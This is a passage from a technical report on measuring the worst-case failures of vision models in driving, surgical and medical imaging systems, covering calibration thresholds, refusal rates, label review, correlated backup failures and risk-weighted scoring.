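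On daytime images, RALC raised SegFormer-B2's mean IoU from 46.8% to 50.6%, but IoU for riders (people on bicycles or motorcycles), a critical class, fell from 35.5% to 21.3%. Riders appear in only 16 of the 250 daytime test images, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But riders cover few pixels, and RALC's error budget counts a mislabelled rider pixel the same as a mislabelled road pixel. The network could therefore mislabel most of a cyclist's pixels and stay well within the budget of 9,694 errors.

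Corrections elsewhere in the image can hide the loss too. On one image, the accepted changes made 32,227 correct pixels wrong, but corrected enough others for RALC to record no loss. Yin also tried a stricter version that does not offset new errors with corrections, which reduced SegFormer-B2's gain in bad conditions from 4.4 points to 3.2. The smaller gain is reasonable if the new errors could affect pixels that show people, but even the stricter version counts pixels instead of people. A developer worried about cyclists would need a separate limit for them and enough calibration images that contain them.

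### Fewer errors on average, more on disputed cases

A developer can also move errors from one group of images to another without limiting their total. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, found this in software that checks a step in gallbladder surgery. Before clipping and cutting the vessel and duct that enter the gallbladder, the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to identify both with certainty, which is called the critical view of safety. Cutting the wrong duct can cause lasting harm, so a program that confirms the view from video could act as a second check.

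The researchers used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. Xiang's group call a video disputed if two experts rated the view insufficient and one rated it sufficient. Of the training videos judged insufficient, 27% were disputed.

The program gives each video a score and confirms the view if the score passes a threshold. The standard method sets the threshold so that the program wrongly confirms about 10% of insufficient videos on average. Xiang and colleagues compared this method with a stricter one that limits the error rate to 10% for disputed videos as well. They fixed both thresholds before obtaining the labels for the 300 test videos.

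| Result on the test videos | Standard threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos wrongly confirmed | 8 of 39 (21%) | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| Other insufficient videos wrongly confirmed | 17 of 199 (9%) | 5 of 199 (3%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 (54%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The standard threshold met its target error rate on average, with 25 errors in 238 insufficient videos (10.5%). Its error rate on disputed videos was about twice as high. Because there were only 39 disputed videos, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 37%, but the figure from the training videos was similar, at 21%.

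### Why better recognition can make this worse

A better program's scores are more likely to match the experts' judgments. It gives low scores to videos that no expert would pass and higher scores to videos that some would. If the developer then resets the threshold to allow 10% errors overall, more of those errors must come from videos the experts disagree about.

For example, take 1,000 insufficient videos, 270 of them disputed, and a threshold that allows 100 wrong confirmations:

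| | Wrong confirmations, clear videos | Wrong confirmations, disputed videos | Error rate on disputed videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current program | 44 of 730 | 56 of 270 | 21% |
| Better program | 22 of 730 | 78 of 270 | 29% |

The total stays at 100 because the developer chose to keep it there. The better program would also confirm more of the sufficient videos. If the developer instead kept the number of confirmed sufficient videos the same and let the errors fall, the better program would not necessarily be worse on disputed videos.

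Xiang and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the three raters are drawn at random from the pool and that the less accurate program is a noisier version of the more accurate one. Real programs may differ in other ways, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Across 11 programs they tested during development, higher accuracy tended to go with more errors on disputed videos (a rank correlation of 0.89), but the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, the less accurate of two programs made more of these errors, 12 against 8.

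It is also debatable whether errors on disputed videos are the dangerous ones. A video that every expert would reject may show a worse view than one that a third of them would accept, and the better program makes fewer errors on the videos that every expert would reject. The researchers argue that telling users "10%" gives them the wrong figure for a large, identifiable group of videos, and that a second check exists for cases where a surgeon may be wrongly confident. They don't assume that disagreement makes the anatomy more dangerous.

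The details of the eight errors support their concern. In five of them, the majority hadn't seen that exactly two structures entered the gallbladder, the criterion most directly tied to cutting the wrong structure. But no dataset of these videos records injuries, so the study can measure only disagreement with an expert panel, not harm.

### What protecting the tail costs

The stricter method tries thresholds from the most cautious downwards. At each one, it tests whether the calibration videos show, with 90% confidence, that the error rate is at most 10% in every protected group. It stops at the last threshold that passes. The protected groups include disputed videos and videos from particular countries and equipment makers. The method also limits confirmations that come too early. It needs the experts' individual votes only for calibration. In the operating theatre, the program applies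 one threshold to every patient.

The drawback is that the program's on-time confirmations fell from 35% to 10% of the sufficient videos. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the program's scores don't separate disputed videos from sufficient ones very well. Even a threshold chosen using the test results could have confirmed at most 24% of the sufficient videos while keeping the error rate on disputed videos to 10%.

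Part of the performance loss comes from requiring more certainty. A less strict method, which protects each group only on average over possible calibration sets, also made two errors on the 39 disputed videos and confirmed 18% of the sufficient ones on time. When the researchers repeated the calibration on resampled development videos, that method broke at least one of its limits in 32% of cases, compared with 1.6% for the stricter one. A hospital that calibrates only once has to use the threshold it gets, so the extra caution may be worthwhile.

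In the last row of the results, the stricter threshold reduced wrong confirmations from 25 in 300 videos to seven. It also removed most of the correct ones, so a confirmation was still right only about half the time, and a surgeon who relied on one would be no safer than before.

### Systems that refuse difficult images

When the gallbladder program doesn't confirm, it prompts the surgeon to keep checking. Many vision systems can similarly refuse an image by passing it to a person or switching to a safer mode. Refusing difficult images improves every tail measure in this report if the tester scores only the remaining images.

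Suppose a model fails on 40 of 1,000 images. Its developer adds a warning signal, and the system now refuses the 200 images it flags, including 30 of the failures. The failure rate on the 800 answered images is 10 in 800, or 1.25%, down from 4%, although the model hasn't changed. The developer could lower the rate further by refusing more images, so a failure rate can't be interpreted without the refusal rate. It is clearer to report shares of all 1,000 images: 79% right, 1% wrong and 20% refused.

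*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) plots selective risk against coverage, a standard way to show the trade-off between them. A warning signal ranks n cases from least to most suspicious, and the system keeps the first k. Coverage is k/n, and selective risk is the average of 1 minus the Dice score over the kept cases. The plot lets a reader compare two systems at the same refusal rate. Because selective risk is a mean, it would be better for a safety evaluation to plot the failure rate or tail average of the kept cases instead.

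The benefit of refusal depends on the warning signal. Hémon and colleagues trained five copies of each network on different parts of the data and used disagreement between the copies as a warning. Sending the most uncertain 20% of structures to a person caught 81% of the 3D network's failures and 75% of the faster network's. If the 3D figure also holds for CT alone, where 10.5% of structures failed, about 2.5% of the unreviewed structures would be failures, and more than half of the reviewed ones would be fine.

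The signal gave no warning for structures that a network missed entirely, so those would pass unreviewed at any refusal rate. Dropping these cases from the evaluation because they have no warning score would make the signal look better than it is.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use software that finds the runway as an aircraft lands to distinguish three reasons for a monitor to refuse an image. The conditions may be outside those the system was designed for, the image may be unlike the training data, or the network's behaviour may suggest an error. These reasons overlap only partly, because a network can handle an unusual image well and fail on a familiar one. Refusing every unusual image therefore makes the system less available without removing all the danger. For this reason, Dario and colleagues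 judge monitors by how much they reduce availability, how much danger they remove and how much danger remains.

Refusals can occur mostly in the conditions where people need the system. A runway detector that refuses 2% of images overall might refuse half of those taken in haze. Its failure rate in haze would look good, but the pilot would have no help on half of the hazy approaches. The tester should report refusals for each stratum and what happens after a refusal, because a radiologist can review a refused scan an hour later, while a driver may have two seconds to take over.

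The stricter gallbladder program confirmed the view in only 15 of 300 videos. In the other 285, it would have shown the surgeon a message to keep checking. Xiang and colleagues warn that surgeons who see that message so often may start to ignore it.

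## Checking whether the low-scoring images are the dangerous ones

An image may score zero because the model missed a pedestrian, because an annotator outlined the wrong object, or because the only pedestrian was eight pixels tall and 200 metres away. The score is the same in all three cases, so somebody has to look at the images.

### Inspecting the tail

1. Sort the images by the score for the class that matters, and take the whole tail that the main measure uses (for the worst 5% of 1,000 images, that is 50).
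2. Mix in a random sample of the other images.
3. Show two reviewers each image with its label and the prediction, but not the score or the model's name.
4. Have them assign each image to a group in the table below. If an image fits two groups, the more serious one applies.
5. Correct the wrong labels, rescore every model in the comparison and recompute the measure. Then inspect the images that have newly entered the tail.

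| Group | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The annotator marked a statue as a pedestrian | Correct the label and rescore |
| Ambiguous label | Two radiologists draw the tumour's edge differently | Score against each expert's outline and report the range |
| Tiny or empty target | A few pixels of spleen at the end of a scan | Keep the score, but report these images separately |
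| Harmless error | The model misses a parked car behind a fence | Keep the score, but don't count a hazardous failure |
| Hazardous failure | The model misses a child at the kerb | Count it and describe it |

The review includes a random sample because wrong labels can also raise a model's score. If the model makes the same mistake as the annotator, the image gets a high score and is not in the tail. Reviewers who check only the tail will correct the labels that lower the model's score but miss the ones that raise it.

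Suppose the worst 50 of 1,000 images have an average score of 0.20. Reviewers find 12 wrong labels (all with scores of zero), 6 ambiguous labels, 14 tiny targets, 11 harmless errors and 7 hazardous failures. With correct labels, the 12 images score about 0.85 and are no longer among the worst 50. The next 12 images, which average 0.50, take their places. The worst-5% average rises from 0.20 to (50 × 0.20 + 12 × 0.50) / 50 = 0.32, although the model hasn't changed.

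The seven hazardous failures are the more useful result. If the 12 new images add none, the seven give a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.4%. But this rate includes only failures with scores low enough to be in the tail. If the reviewers also check 100 images outside the tail and find no hazardous failures, up to 3% of such images could still be hazardous failures. That is about 28 images, four times as many as in the tail.

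### Images that most models get wrong

A quick way to find suspicious labels is to run several models and look at the images on which most of them do badly. Wang and colleagues noted the worst image for each of their 15 networks. On DeepGlobe Land, 13 networks had the same worst image, and on COCO-Stuff, 11 did. On Cityscapes, every network's worst image was one of the same two. Agreement was much weaker on ADE20K and PASCAL Context, where no image was the worst for more than three networks.

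In two of the COCO-Stuff images, annotators had mislabelled objects as "stuff", the dataset's term for shapeless material such as sky or grass, and most of the networks scored zero on those images. When most models score zero on an image, there is therefore good reason to check its label before attributing the failure to the models.

Some datasets also have two sets of labels for each image, one by class and one by object, so a program can look for contradictions between them. Wang's group found nearly 50 in Cityscapes and ADE20K, all but one in training images. This check takes little effort, but it can't find a label that is wrong in both sets.

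Which images get inspected depends on the score used to rank them. Wang's group picked the worst images by IoU averaged over the classes in each image, and on Cityscapes every network's worst image scored between 41% and 47%. An image like the earlier example, which scored 82.5% even though the model missed the only pedestrian, would never be picked.

### When the target is small

Images with small targets can make up much of the lowest-scoring group. *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* examined the 135 lowest-scoring of 1,343 brain scans, all with a mean Dice below 0.79. The enhancing part of the tumour had a median volume of 1.04 mL in these scans and 18.66 mL in the rest. The study's effect size implies that a randomly chosen low-scoring scan has a smaller enhancing tumour than a randomly chosen other scan about 90% of the time, rising to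 97% for the lowest-scoring 5% of scans.

Geometry explains part of this. If a model draws the outline of a spherical tumour 1 mm inside the true edge all the way round, the Dice score is 0.91 for a tumour of 18.66 mL but 0.75 for one of 1.04 mL. The same error may be harmless in both cases.

Failing on a small tumour can still be harmful. In one of the study's example scans, the network missed a small enhancing tumour, and missing a 1 mL metastasis could change a patient's treatment. Reviewers should therefore note whether the model outlined a small tumour badly or missed it entirely, since the two errors can have similar scores. Size doesn't fully explain the low scores, because among tumours of similar volume, those in several separate pieces tended to score lower.

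### Backup models that fail together

When models share a low score because they really did fail, one of them can't serve as a backup for the other. Suppose two models each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. In general, for two models with the same failure rate p and a correlation ρ between their failures,

chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

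If each model misses 1% of pedestrians and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same pedestrian about 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as if their misses were independent. Adding the backup model then halves the number of missed pedestrians, whereas it would divide that number by 100 if the misses were independent.

Correlations of that size do occur. *Different Models, Shared Failures* tested 11 public encoders, networks that other groups had trained to turn a picture into numerical features. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a small segmentation layer on top of it for five medical tasks. They counted a Dice score in roughly the lowest third as a failure. They then calculated each set's effective number, the number of independent models it is equivalent to, using the earlier formula for several images of one patient with models in place of images.

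Sets of four different encoders had an average effective number of 1.56 for polyps and 2.92 for the optic disc at the back of the eye. The polyp figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

Training the encoders further on the task didn't reliably help. For the optic cup, a hollow within the disc, it reduced the effective number from 2.42 to about 1.7. The study also tested three ready-made models for outlining abdominal organs, two of them versions of the same system. On CT scans, the three together had an effective number of 1.07, so the second and third added almost nothing.

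Failures in the lowest third are much milder than those a backup is meant to catch, and severe failures could be more or less correlated than mild ones. Three of the five tasks had 120 test images or fewer, far too few to measure the overlap between failures that occur 1% of the time. The effective number also doesn't give the chance that all the models fail at once. A team that relies on a backup should count the hazardous images on which both models fail. It may do better with a different kind of sensor, such as radar, because glare doesn't affect radar the way it affects a camera.

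### From a low score to a dangerous path

Sun and colleagues tested whether a driving planner's score tracks danger. The scores apply to planned paths rather than the output of a vision model. The usual score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and an expert driver's path, measured here over five seconds.

Their method, FluidTest, starts with the annotators' judgements described earlier, on whether each planned path adds a threat compared with the expert's. AI agents then try to identify the threat from a list of 32 kinds based on California's driver handbook. People review the cases that the agents can't settle. These are the results on their 151 scenes, which come from WOD-E2E:

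| Planner | Displacement error | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the expert but added threats most often, while RAP strayed furthest and added them least often. Poutine's displacement was only 18 cm smaller than RAP's, but the 14-point gap in threats is unlikely to be chance on 151 scenes. The researchers built their own version of Poutine because the original wasn't public, so the result may not hold exactly for the original.

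For a single planner, scenes with larger displacement errors tended to have more threats, especially at the extremes. The relationship was weaker in comparisons between planners, because displacement treats a two-metre error towards a cyclist the same as one into an empty lane. Displacement can therefore help a tester choose which scenes to inspect, but it is a poor basis for choosing between planners.

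WOD-E2E's rating score, which compares a planned path with a few paths that people have rated, did worse. In one scene, VMA's planned path headed for the edge of the road but scored 10 out of 10, because the calculation relies heavily on distance and can go wrong on sharp bends.

The worst-scoring tenths of scenes for Poutine and RAP overlapped less by human rating (25%) than by displacement (56%). Sun's group concludes that the ratings are an unstable way to find hard scenes, and that threat labels are better because 73% of RAP's flagged scenes were also flagged for Poutine. That comparison is misleading because larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 16 scenes out of 151 would overlap by about 11%, but annotators flagged 80 scenes for Poutine, so random flags would overlap by about 53%. Displacement's 56% is therefore further above chance than the threat labels' 73%. Low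 overlap also isn't necessarily a fault in a score, since two planners may have different weaknesses.

Annotators need training to judge threats consistently. Three of the researchers agreed on 79% of the scenes, but two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. Two of the three researchers had also given noisier labels at first, and improved after seeing more worked examples. Anyone sorting low-scoring images into harmless and hazardous failures should expect noisy labels at first and prepare worked examples before the review starts.

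### Putting danger into the score

Instead of judging each image by hand, a tester can build danger into the score. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, propose an IoU that gives each wrong pixel a weight w for its relevance:

weighted IoU = TP / (TP + sum of w over all wrong pixels)

Correct pixels keep a weight of 1 because they pose no risk. The example from the start of this report has 60 correct pixels, 20 false alarms and 40 misses, so its ordinary IoU is 0.50. If the object is a nearby person and every wrong pixel has a weight of 1.5, the score falls to 60 / (60 + 90) = 0.40. If the object is distant vegetation and the weight is 0.5, the score rises to 0.67.

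The weights combine several criteria. Some concern danger, such as how crowded the area is, how soon a collision could happen and how serious it is to confuse two classes. Others concern difficulty. One of these gives more weight to errors where the network was unsure, so a confident mistake counts for less. In a car, a confident mistake may be more dangerous, because the planner gets no warning of it.

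The formula has a bigger problem with the lowest-scoring images. If the model misses an object completely, TP is zero, so the score is zero whatever the weights, and a missed child scores the same as a missed bush. Relevance weighting can reorder partial failures, but a tester has to rank complete misses in some other way.

One option is to count only the errors that would make the system do something dangerous. Kaul and colleagues' braking estimates for missed cars are an example. This option requires a threshold for what counts as dangerous and treats every error beyond it as equally bad.

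Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, estimate how much risk an error adds to the whole system. They model what the controller would do next, with and without the error, and how the situation could develop:

added risk = risk after the error − risk with correct perception

Their risk figure can be the average cost over all possible futures. A more cautious choice is the average over only the worst fraction of them, which is the CVaR described earlier.

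The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. In the simplest example, a motor has to keep a pole upright, using a network that estimates the pole's angle from camera images. If the pole leans by 0.2 radians and the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes it back. If the network estimates zero, the motor does nothing and the pole keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so they count equally in an ordinary accuracy score.

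Their main application is a camera that looks for other aircraft. Missing an aircraft adds the most risk when there is just enough time to avoid a collision. It adds very little when the aircraft are so close that they will collide anyway. A score that simply gives more weight to closer objects would give the most to misses that no longer make a difference.

The researchers used these estimates to choose training images and to adjust the loss function. They tested the resulting detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would end in a near collision if the aircraft took no action. Aircraft using the new detectors had 37% fewer near collisions than those using ordinary ones. Choosing riskier training images alone reduced near collisions by 33%.

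The simulated aircraft flew in straight lines, and the researchers counted only missed detections, because a false alarm in their system wastes effort but doesn't cause a collision. In a car, a false alarm can cause a collision by making the car brake hard. The estimates also depend on the controller, so a team that changes its planner has to recalculate them.

### Equal error rates, unequal risk

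Even without a full simulation, a tester can ask where equally frequent errors do the most harm. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that drives either fast or slowly, and either at an intersection or between intersections. "Fast" means above 15 metres per second (54 km/h), where a crash can cause serious injuries. Sometimes the car has to brake for a hazard ahead, which it may briefly overlook.

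In one set of experiments, the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000, but in only one of the four situations at a time. Errors during fast driving caused more serious accidents between intersections than at them. Errors during slow driving caused only minor accidents, and those were more common at intersections.

Exposure probably explains much of the difference at high speed. In the driving data behind the model, cars went directly from cruising fast to braking fast 2,870 times between intersections but only twice within one. A detector that failed at the same rate in both places would therefore have far more chances to do harm between intersections.

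When the car could overlook hazards in all four situations, the chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. That total is less reliable than the comparison, because it depends on how often a late detection ends in a crash, which the researchers say may be impossible to measure accurately. They also consider a miss rate of one in 1,000 very optimistic.

### From a failure rate to crashes per hour

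The same factors can turn a failure rate into an expected number of harmful events. Suppose a detector misses the vehicle ahead in 0.1% of frames during encounters in which the car has to brake. The car also has radar that can trigger emergency braking. A miss becomes dangerous if it lasts at least two seconds.

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per hour of fast driving between intersections | 170 | Popov and colleagues | 170 per hour |
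| Frames per encounter | 40 (4 seconds at 10 a second) | Assumed | 40 per encounter |
| Frames with a miss | 0.1% | Assumed test result | 0.04 per encounter |
| Average length of a run of misses | 8 frames (0.8 seconds) | Popov and colleagues | 0.005 runs per encounter |
| Runs of at least 2 seconds | 8.2% | Calculated | 0.00041 per encounter, or 0.07 per hour |
| Radar fails to react | 5% | Assumed | 0.0035 per hour |
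| The situation ends in a crash | 1% | Assumed | 0.000035 per hour |

The 8.2% is e^(−2/0.8), the share of runs that would last at least two seconds if run lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.8 seconds. The figure in the last row is low because most braking is routine and a late reaction usually does no damage.

The result is about one crash per 29,000 hours. According to Popov and colleagues, human drivers in Germany average fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours, so this car would crash at least three times as often.

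The crash rate depends on the failure rate per frame, how long each run of misses lasts, and how often the radar misses the same vehicles as the camera. If the average run of misses lasts 1.6 seconds instead of 0.8, with the same 0.1% of frames missed, the crash rate rises by about 75%. If every miss lasts a single frame, the crash rate is practically zero. If the radar misses half of the vehicles the camera misses, instead of 5%, because it tends to fail on the same ones, the crash rate is ten times as high.

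The last two percentages in the table are also the hardest to measure. If each is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the estimate is wrong by a factor of nine. A team that publishes such an estimate should give a range and show which assumptions affect it most.

Carmakers need this kind of argument to show that a vehicle is safe, as well as for their own planning. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a broken part, such as a camera system overlooking a pedestrian, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Popov and colleagues describe the standards in this field as guardrails that leave open how to prove a vehicle safe enough for public roads. They think the manufacturer must at least show that the accident rate is below a required limit. The calculation above can directly use a failure rate at a meaningful threshold, but not a worst-5%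 average, which doesn't show how many of the images were dangerous failures.
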